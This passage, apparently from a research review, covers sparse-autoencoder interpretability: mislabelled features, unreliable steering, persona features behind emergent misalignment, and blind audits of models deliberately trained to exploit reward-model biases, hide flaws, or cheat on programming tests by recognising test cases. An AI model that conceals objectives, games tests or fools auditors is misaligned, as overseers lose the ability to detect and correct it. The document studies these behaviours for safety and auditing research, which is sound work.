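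A simplified example shows how this can make steering unreliable. Suppose the model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with one feature for each day. Wednesday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at about (0.62, 0.78). Adding the Thursday feature to a Wednesday activation at strength 1 gives (1.62, 0.78), which points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. At strength 3, the result points closer to Thursday but is 3.7 times as far from the centre as it should be. Also switching off the Wednesday feature would solve the problem here, but in a diluted dictionary each day involves several features that also respond to other days.

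Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain several known problems, including brittle steering, misleading labels and differences between the features that dictionaries learn from different random seeds. Their explanation for the seed differences fits the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features can still reflect reproducible structure. But Bhalla and colleagues didn't test whether the features that change between seeds, or fail at steering, are the ones that belong to curves. Most of the concepts they studied also have a natural order or cycle, such as dates and colours. Other features, such as one for a single landmark, may work well as a single direction, so it is unclear how much of a typical dictionary the problem affects.

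One remedy is to look for groups of features after training. Bhalla and colleagues used a statistical model to find features that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered the known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The more obvious method of comparing the features' directions did not recover the known groups. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make it unreliable.

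Goodfire's proposed replacement learns the groups during training. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun call the straight-line assumption "fundamentally limiting", although they acknowledge it has been surprisingly powerful. Their method switches whole blocks of directions on and off, so one block can represent every value of a concept. In the image model DINOv3, they found most concepts needed two to four dimensions. The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), is about visual concepts, so it doesn't show whether the method would work as well on a language model.

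Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in the Latent Space interview that steering in the company's first API worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning. Classifiers trained on raw activations were often better than those trained on features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data. One exception was a system for finding personal data in messages to the AI services of Rakuten, a Japanese retailer. Deng thinks features helped there because the training data was noisy.

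Goodfire now has a commercial interest in newer methods, but these admissions concern its own earlier product and match Sprejer and colleagues' independent results on steering. Goodfire has not abandoned sparse autoencoders, which its May post still describes as useful for people who keep their limits in mind.

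## Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o findings repeated on smaller open models

Researchers have rerun two sets of closed-model experiments on open models. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main Claude 3 Sonnet tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Others searched Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for the "persona" features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, which can make a model behave maliciously. The basic results held up in both cases, but many features didn't do what their labels suggested.

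### A coffee feature that works

Ronge and colleagues used the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries for the residual stream, with 32,768 features per layer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels. The researchers wanted a feature with as clear a meaning as Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, and chose feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

In a passage about a café, the feature activated most strongly on "coffee" and less strongly on related words. The pattern was the same in German and Japanese translations, though the feature did not activate on some specialist terms, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". The researchers also wrote 16 sentences, four for each of Anthropic's four levels of relevance, on subjects from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. The feature's average and maximum activations both rose with each level. This test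 would have exposed a completely wrong label, but 16 sentences are too few to reveal occasional mistakes.

Steering also worked. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. At a strength of 2, it wrote about coffee instead. At −2, it no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil.

Three more abstract features also matched their labels. When the researchers strengthened a feature for regret and sadness, the model wrote that the best thing that ever happened to it was the day it lost its sight. A feature for lists turned a description of photosynthesis into a list of pigments, and a feature for hypothetical statements filled the text with "would have".

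### "Coffee" and "coffin"

A feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". In the café passage it didn't respond to the word "coffee", which Llama processes as a single token. Suppressing the feature in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

Strengthening the same feature did make the model write fluently about coffee. The label is therefore wrong about what activates the feature but right about its effect on at least one prompt. This may be because layer 29 is close to the output, where many features help choose the next word. A feature that makes "coff" more likely would lead to "coffee" after "My favorite drink is" and "coffin" in a passage about a funeral.

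Ronge and colleagues found two similar cases in layer 18:

- A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" also activates on "morsel" and "morals". Strengthening it changed the answer to a question about North Africa from Algeria to Morocco, but it also made the model write "morning" repeatedly in a description of a day.
- A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activates on exposure in photography. Suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about camera settings.

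In all three cases, what activates the feature is consistent with what steering does, and only the label is wrong. The label "words containing 'coff'" would have predicted both the activations and the steering effect. Automatic labelling can find such patterns, since it labelled a feature in layer 1 "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". A detection test that included passages about coffins would probably have caught the mistake in layer 29.

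Ronge and colleagues go further and conclude that features for strings of letters undermine the claim that sparse autoencoders extract human concepts. They are right about these features, but a language model has to handle spelling as well as meaning, so even a perfect dictionary would contain some features for letters.

The exposure feature could also result from the dictionary's small size, and a larger dictionary might separate photographic exposure from exposure to hazards. Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Even the smallest had 32 times as many features as the Llama dictionary for layer 18. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the feature, the label or the steering is at fault.

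### Five coffee features in one layer

Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, and the whole model has more than 150. To see whether the five differ, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "barista" and "latte art" for café culture. If the labels were informative, each set of terms should have activated the matching feature most. Only two of the five sets did, and they concluded that one can't tell the features apart by their labels.

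However, their steering results suggest that the features themselves differ. The researchers also steered so strongly that the text broke down, and each feature then produced its own vocabulary.

| Label of the feature | Typical words when steered very strongly |
|---|---|
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | wine, sparkling, glasses |
| mentions of coffee and related terms | beans, grounds, grinder |
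| references to coffee and coffee-related experiences | brew, brewing, brewed |
| references to cafés and coffee culture | café, tables, laptops |
| references to coffee and its cultural significance | tea, estate, leaf, grade |

The feature labeled as coffee's "cultural significance" appears to be mostly about the tea trade. Extreme steering may not show what a feature normally does, but these look more like five different features with vague or wrong labels than five copies of one feature.

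The labels also don't show how much a feature depends on context. The wine and coffee feature responds after "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison", but not to "coffee" on its own. A layer 17 feature for coffee-related topics activates on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which is reasonable for a topic feature.

Some labels can't be right. For example, a feature in layer 15 is labelled as mentions of climate change but is active on 97% of all tokens. Goodfire had worried about features that are active on most tokens in TopK dictionaries like Llama Scope's. Other features activate far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any word, probably because of the extremely large first-token activations that the Qwen team excluded.

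### How much steering is enough?

Three features in different layers have the same label, "references to coffee". The table summarises how the model continued "My favorite drink is" with each of them.

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | margarita, then some coffee | no coffee | no coffee |
| 5 | garbled | coffee | no coffee |
| 10 | garbled | coffee | coffee |
| 20 | garbled | coffee, slightly odd | coffee |
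| 30 | garbled | garbled | coffee |
| 50 | garbled | garbled | garbled |

Ronge and colleagues take this as a sign that steering is fragile, but part of the difference comes from the units. They describe the strength as a multiple of the feature's current activation, but their list of settings indicates that they added that multiple of the feature's direction. The second reading is more plausible, because multiplying an inactive feature's activation would leave it at zero. They also found that coffee features have larger activations in later layers, so a strength of 5 is a big change in layer 6 and a small one in layer 29. Measuring strength relative to each feature's maximum activation, as Anthropic did, would probably bring the working ranges closer together.

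Some results are harder to explain. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced a mention of coffee at 5, but of hot tea at 6 and 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon.

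The soccer answer could be due to chance, because the researchers show only one continuation for each strength, and the model picks words partly at random. They fixed the random seed, but their tables still give two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is". Generating a hundred continuations at each strength and counting how many mention tennis would be more informative. The robin is less likely to be due to chance, since it appeared at all three strengths.

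Anthropic tested steering more systematically in a later study of 29 features and found that steering at moderate strengths did little damage to a model's general abilities. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect would also pass that test.

The paper doesn't estimate how common these problems are, so we can't tell whether 5% or 50% of features are misleading. It uses hand-picked examples from one model and one set of dictionaries. It argues that a few easily found failures are already a concern if people want to rely on features for safety. That is a good reason to test any single feature before trusting it.

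The labels seem to be the main cause of most of the clearest failures, including "coffin", "Morocco", climate change and the tea trade. The dictionary's size is a plausible cause of the exposure problem, and the unpredictable steering may reflect a limit of the method itself. Researchers could test the role of size without training anything, because Llama Scope includes a dictionary for layer 18 with four times as many features. If most of the failures persisted with better labelling and the wider dictionary, the method itself would be the most likely cause.

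### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

OpenAI's experiments started from a behaviour that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to write code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

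Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for features behind this change. They trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token, on 136 billion tokens of activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or of bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. The search for features had four steps:

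1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activation $\bar f_i$ had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, averaged over nine fine-tuned models.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
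4. They steered with each of the 40 at a range of strengths, used the highest one that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent, and selected the ten most effective features.

Feature 10, named the "toxic persona", was the most effective of the ten. It activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks in chats, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

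Steering the original GPT-4o towards feature 10 made it answer like a comically evil character. According to OpenAI, steering the fine-tuned models away from it almost completely removed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, but worked less well for bad legal advice. Steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of characters from its original training text, including villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening the villain character is an easy way for the model to fit the fine-tuning data, but it also changes answers on every other subject. In support of this explanation, steering with feature 10, without any fine-tuning, made GPT-4o better at predicting the bad advice in all the datasets but worse at predicting almost all the good advice.

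The feature might also give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers chose the feature already knowing which behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, feature 10 came 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Someone who didn't know about the problem would have had to pick these features out of the list.

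Fine-tuning the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1% without using a sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues that also did without one, finding a direction that controls misalignment from the average difference between activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues say sparse autoencoders helped them make progress faster than simpler methods, but they don't report a direct comparison.

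### Persona features in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, used a similar approach on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They did the work in May 2025 during an Anthropic fellowship, so it is independent of OpenAI but not of Anthropic. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study, then published their early results and dictionaries.

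| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Features per dictionary | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Dictionary's training data | 136 billion tokens of pretraining text | 0.5 billion tokens, about 30% chat |
| Fine-tuning data | insecure code and eight kinds of bad advice | bad medical advice |
| Activations compared | average over the prompt | last token before the answer |
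| Features shortlisted | 1,000 | 200 |

Arditi and Chen subtracted the original model's average activation vector from the fine-tuned model's, then looked for the features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the difference. They didn't compare feature activations directly.

To measure the effect of steering, the researchers wrote 32 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One question asked whether to return a lost wallet containing $500. The most effective features were concentrated in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and 11 to 15 of Qwen. The researchers used Claude's labels, the steering results and their own judgement to pick ten features that seemed relevant from the top 200 in one layer of each model.

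Several of the features resemble those in GPT-4o. A Llama feature activates on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it made the model describe plans for mass destruction. Qwen has features for sarcasm and fictional villains. Switching off the ten features in each fine-tuned model substantially reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

The shortlist did not depend much on the fine-tuning run. When Arditi and Chen fine-tuned Llama with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 features were the same each time, including all ten they had picked. For Qwen, 158 were the same, but these included only five of the ten picked features. Each model's runs used the same dictionaries, so they don't test Paulo and Belrose's finding that a new dictionary would have many different features.

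The dictionary's training data seemed to matter more. For layer 11 of Llama, dictionaries trained partly or wholly on chats contained many more relevant features than one trained only on pretraining text. This fits Goodfire's experience with steering chat models. OpenAI's dictionary contained persona features though it was trained without chat data, perhaps because it was 16 times as large and was trained on about 270 times as much data.

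Many of the "bad" features also became stronger after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less so. Arditi and Chen had no firm explanation, but suggested that chat training suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning partly undoes that suppression. In OpenAI's experiments, the change in feature 10 perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models. If the open-model result is typical, a similar early-warning monitor would need a carefully chosen threshold to avoid flagging harmless fine-tuning.

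### Four open models, up to 27 billion parameters

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more independent test in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They reused Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen, and Google's for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they compared a version fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This cancels out changes that any training on the subject would cause.

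They then chose about 30 features per model whose labels suggested a connection to misalignment, and steered the well-behaved models with them. The table gives the highest share of misaligned answers out of 240. For steering, it includes only results with at most 10% incoherent answers.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Best feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
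| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The fine-tuning figures are the highest in the paper's results for the three fields. Its summary table gives lower fine-tuning figures for Llama and Qwen, which make steering look slightly stronger than fine-tuning on Llama. With 240 answers, the difference between steering and fine-tuning on Llama could be chance, but the difference on Gemma 3 27B is too large for that.

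The best Gemma 3 feature activates on attempts to jailbreak the model into an evil mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Three of the four effective Llama features were also on Arditi and Chen's list. One of them, feature 130649, is labeled "Propagandistic Praise" in one study and described as grandiose, supremacist language in the other.

These results also suggest that labels were useful for narrowing down a search but poor at predicting what an individual feature would do, which is consistent with Ronge and colleagues' examples. Only 25 of the 126 features that Vetter and colleagues selected by label (20%) caused misalignment, but features picked at random from the same shortlists almost never did. On Llama, the best misalignment rate averaged 2.2% for the selected features and 0.06% for random ones. OpenAI avoided much of the problem with labels by steering with all 1,000 shortlisted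 features before interpreting the best ones.

Strengthening features that weaken during harmful fine-tuning can also reduce misalignment. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a GPT-4o feature most active at the marker that begins each assistant answer. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama, where strengthening a feature for the assistant describing its role reduced misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. Features for safety warnings in Qwen and polite uncertainty in Gemma 2 were about as effective. Models fine-tuned on bad security advice were harder to correct.

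Suppressing harmful features was less reliable. Suppressing one Gemma 2 feature brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fields, but suppressing the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently remove it. A feature can be enough to produce bad behaviour without being the main cause of it in a particular fine-tuned model.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found that a single persona direction gave only partial control over misalignment in Qwen2.5. Removing it roughly halved the 21% misalignment caused by openly harmful data. Adding it to another model with the same pretraining made 2.8% of that model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction.

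The open models also responded much as GPT-4o had to fine-tuning on human-written text. Wang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed human-written code and answers barely activated the toxic persona and caused little misalignment unless the model also became incoherent. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on edited versions of these pages mostly made the models incoherent. But when Gemma 3 27B was fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the pages as inspiration, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random pages. It is still unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the AI-written style made this text more effective than the edited pages at causing misalignment.

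## Looking for hidden behaviours in altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B

The researchers who found persona features already knew that their models gave malicious answers. An auditor starts without that knowledge and may not know whether anything is wrong. Researchers practise auditing on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told about the flaw can find it. In all the studies below, the researchers also trained the models not to reveal the flaw when asked.

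Such audits are the most direct test so far of whether sparse autoencoders help with safety. Most of the evidence on open models comes from altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50. Anthropic published or took part in all of these studies, so none is independent in the sense used here, but outsiders can download the altered Llama models and repeat the work.

### Four teams and an altered Claude

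Anthropic ran the first of these audits on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. The flaw involved reward models, which developers use when they train a chatbot on human feedback. People rate only some of the chatbot's answers, and a reward model that imitates their ratings scores the rest. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to give answers that score well but that people don't want.

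*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic created an extreme case. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, which they called biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate even when it makes no sense. They trained Claude on AI-written documents that presented the biases as the findings of an Oxford study, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

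Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself and identify more than 90% of the biases. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
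| 2 | model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | model and training data only | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | questions and answers only | never, after 14+ | never, after 70+ |

The main training dataset given to the first three teams had 4.5 million texts, including about 450 of the invented documents. All three teams succeeded by finding some of those documents.

- **Team 1** had the model read the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the final full stop. After almost 200 features, its one researcher reached a feature whose strongest examples were about reward-model biases.
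- **Team 2** collected odd habits by chatting with the model and found a feature that activated when an answer abruptly changed subject, for instance to recommend a film. After a longer search, it wrote a prompt listing the habits it had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward-model biases.
- **Team 3** wrote the first few words of the model's answers and let it continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for two fictional people's names turned up one of the documents.

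Team 1's time of 90 minutes overstates how quickly people solved the problem with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member in New York solved the problem before most members in California were awake. Anthropic then made that person Team 1 and the others Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group, and the rest of that group took longer than Team 3, which had no sparse autoencoders.

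Team 4's failure doesn't show that sparse autoencoders were necessary either, because the team also lacked the training data and its members came from outside Anthropic.

### Features compared with a text search

Marks and colleagues later tried a simpler method, using a small, separate language model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence. One of the invented documents was the 20th closest match, so Team 1 could have solved the game without a sparse autoencoder. The search also didn't involve the altered Claude, so Team 1's feature may have been responding only to text about AI systems behaving oddly, which would reveal nothing about what Claude had learned.

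Sparse autoencoders had a clearer advantage when the input was an example of the behaviour. Text searches that started from such examples usually failed, because a poem with a verse about itself doesn't resemble an article about reward models. In a dictionary of a million features, one for reward-model biases still ranked 51st by total activation on a poem of this kind, and 18th when the model wrote that wedding rings are made of gold and needlessly added gold's atomic number.

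The same feature was often active before the model had written anything. For each of 100 ordinary questions, Marks and colleagues recorded which features were active on the marker that begins the assistant's answer. Only 83 of the million features were active on more than 90% of the markers, and two of these were about reward-model biases. An auditor could read through all 83 without looking for a particular flaw. However, the researchers thought to look there only after noticing that one of the features was often active on the marker.

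Steering worked less well. For some biases, strengthening a reward-model feature made the biased text less likely, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Ranking features by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, still brought up the right ones. In a brief test, steering with honesty-related features didn't expose the hidden aim, though the same technique had led Claude 3 Sonnet to admit that it couldn't forget a word.

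Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but that confirming this would take more blind tests. Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent that could chat with the model, search the data and use interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The post names interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning as the keys to solving the game.

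### Feature 30277

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same invented documents but reinforced the behaviour more simply, by training Llama to prefer answers that exploited more biases over those that exploited fewer.

Llama also learned to exploit biases it had only read about, but the evidence for a general aim is weaker than for Claude. Both studies showed the model a news article about a new bias and checked whether it changed its answers to match. Claude became more likely to do so when the article attributed the bias to reward models rather than to people such as mathematicians, and this gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama, the gap grew only slightly, which could have been due to chance.

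Prompting also revealed less about the biases in the altered Llama than in the altered Claude. When the altered Claude wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples contained information about the biases, and when it completed ordinary text about the assistant, 11.4% did. Both rates were close to zero for Llama.

Sheshadri and colleagues then turned to Goodfire's dictionary. They ran the altered model on the prompts from its own training and added up each feature's activation on the marker before the answer:

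$$A_i = \sum_{p} f_i(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the residual stream on that marker for prompt $p$. They inspected the 20 features with the highest totals, and one of these, feature 30277, stood out. In the model's answers, it activates where the model

- adds a country's population in brackets,
- writes numbers with unnecessary decimal places,
- recommends films,
- encourages the user to vote, or
- answers a question about differences with a compare-and-contrast list.

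These habits have little in common except that, according to the invented documents, reward models score them highly. The feature also activates on the documents' mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had linked its habits to what it had learned about reward models.

In the original Llama, however, feature 30277 activates mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms and discussions of technology. It also activates on text about machine learning, which may be why it became associated with reward models.

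The link between the habits and the documents is suggestive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and picked the feature from a list of 20. They also examined the original model on ordinary chats rather than on the altered model's answers. Population figures and decimals look somewhat technical, so the original feature might respond to them anyway, though that wouldn't explain the film recommendations. Running the original Llama on the same answers would show how much of the pattern came from the new training.

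No team tried using this feature to find the flaw, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether doing so would have helped. An auditor relying on examples from the original model would have seen a feature that seemed mostly about chemistry, and might well have moved on.

### A dictionary made before the flaw

Anthropic trained its dictionaries on the altered Claude's activations, using data that included the invented documents, so the dictionaries could learn features specifically for reward-model biases. The examples that activated these features most strongly then led directly to the documents.

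Goodfire trained its dictionary on the original Llama's activations from ordinary chats. It used neither the altered model nor the documents, so no feature could specialise in the invented biases. Anything new the altered model represents can activate an existing feature only if its direction overlaps with that feature's.

A small calculation shows what this can do. Suppose the altered model represents "reward models like this" along a new direction, with strength 5. Suppose the closest feature has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with that direction and a bias of −0.5. Its activation is

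$$5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$$

If no other feature responds, the reconstruction contains 1.5 times the old feature's direction. The squared error is $25 - 2 \times 1.5 \times 2 + 1.5^2 = 21.25$, or 85% of the new signal's squared length. The old feature activates, but only weakly and with a label that describes something else, and most of the new signal stays in the error term.

An auditor can correct the label by collecting new examples from the altered model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. But this requires text in which the behaviour occurs. Developers can look for such text in their training data, which outside auditors rarely have.

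Another option is to train the dictionary further on the altered model, as Galichin and colleagues did with the distilled Llama. The choice of text can matter a lot. The dictionaries that Anthropic's teams used during the game were trained on a mix with about 3% chat data. Marks and colleagues later got better reward-model features by leaving the chats out, and were surprised that such a small share made a difference.

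If an unmodified dictionary were good enough, auditors could use it on every altered version of a model. Feature 30277 is one encouraging example, and a much larger study has since tested the idea on 14 behaviours.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, are obvious in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

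The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on AI-written documents that described the behaviour. Each pair has an easier version and a harder one, which withstands questioning better.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the altered Llama, and in most of the tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896. The table gives the success rates for chat alone and for some of the tools.

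| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected all the responses. Without the helper, agents often ignored their tool, and they never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. An earlier analysis of the benchmark, which Sheshadri and colleagues summarised in March 2026, put the success rate for chat alone at about 37%.

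Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. They were one of five white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals. On the easier models trained on documents, the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the easier models trained on conversations, there was almost no difference. On the harder models, the tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a form of steering that encourages the model to confess.

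So in this test, an auditor with a sparse autoencoder did not do better than one with simpler tools. That is a clear negative result for the tool as the researchers built it, but the tool used only a small part of what the dictionary could provide. It worked in four steps:

1. The researchers ran each altered model on 50 fixed questions, many of them about secrets or hidden goals.
2. At each token, they took the 50 features with the highest activation and looked up their labels.
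3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features for punctuation, single words and general assistant behaviour.
4. It then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a single specific topic, and the researchers dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

The agent received the resulting list but couldn't run the dictionary on its own prompts, which Team 1 had been able to do with Claude. This limitation matters for behaviours that depend on context. Feature 30277 activated where the altered Llama was exploiting a bias, and a fixed set of questions about secrets may never trigger a model's hidden behaviour.

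The tool also ranked features by their activation in the altered model alone, so many of the strongest features would presumably be just as strong in the original Llama. Arditi and Chen avoided this problem by looking for features that matched the difference between the two models.

The filters may also have removed useful evidence. The researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to reject features about AI systems and about the assistant's style of communication, because these turn up in any chat model. But one of the 14 behaviours is a style that becomes more enthusiastic during a conversation. A similar filter might have hidden the reward-model feature that Team 1 found. Some filtering was necessary, though, because when the researchers tried different cut-offs on 12 of the models, the lower ones let through too much noise.

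### A clue the agent used and one it missed

Sparse autoencoders helped most clearly with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the easier version trained on documents, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The list of features from the sparse autoencoder included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. It then found that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other things.

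If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons. The researchers had 56 models to choose an example from, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the features connect directly to the agent's questions. Other tools worked even better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with either text completion or started answers when it had the helper.

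In another case, the agent had relevant evidence but couldn't use it. One of the altered models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature labelled as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. An expert might have responded by giving the model a problem with no solution. The agent instead asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

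Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence without making the agent more successful. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour, and a long list of features gives the agent many false leads. Misleading evidence can make the agent perform worse than it would with no tool. For example, steering towards honesty often led models to confess to faults they didn't have.

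The gap isn't specific to sparse autoencoders, since agents also misread summaries of conversations that openly described the increasingly enthusiastic model. In 2026, Anthropic tested a different task, in which an AI predictor judged whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. There too, predictors with a sparse autoencoder or another tool for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the conversation.

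### Secrets in Gemma and Llama

Sparse autoencoders looked more useful when the auditor already knew what kind of secret to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model to use a piece of information without revealing it. A small language model then tried to guess the secret from the output of one tool.

| Altered model | Secret | Auditor | Guesses |
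|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | a word the model gives hints about, such as "gold" | Gemma 3 4B | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | the user's gender | Gemma 3 4B | 1, from two options |
| Llama 3.3 70B | an instruction written in code in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 |

To choose which features to show the auditor, Cywiński and colleagues gave each one a score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log \frac{1}{d_f}$$

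Here $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation on the selected tokens, and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A feature with an average activation of 5 that is active half the time scores $5 \times 0.69 \approx 3.5$. One with an average activation of 2 that is active once in 10,000 times scores $2 \times 9.21 \approx 18.4$. This lowers the scores of features that are active on almost everything, without using a language model to select which topics matter.

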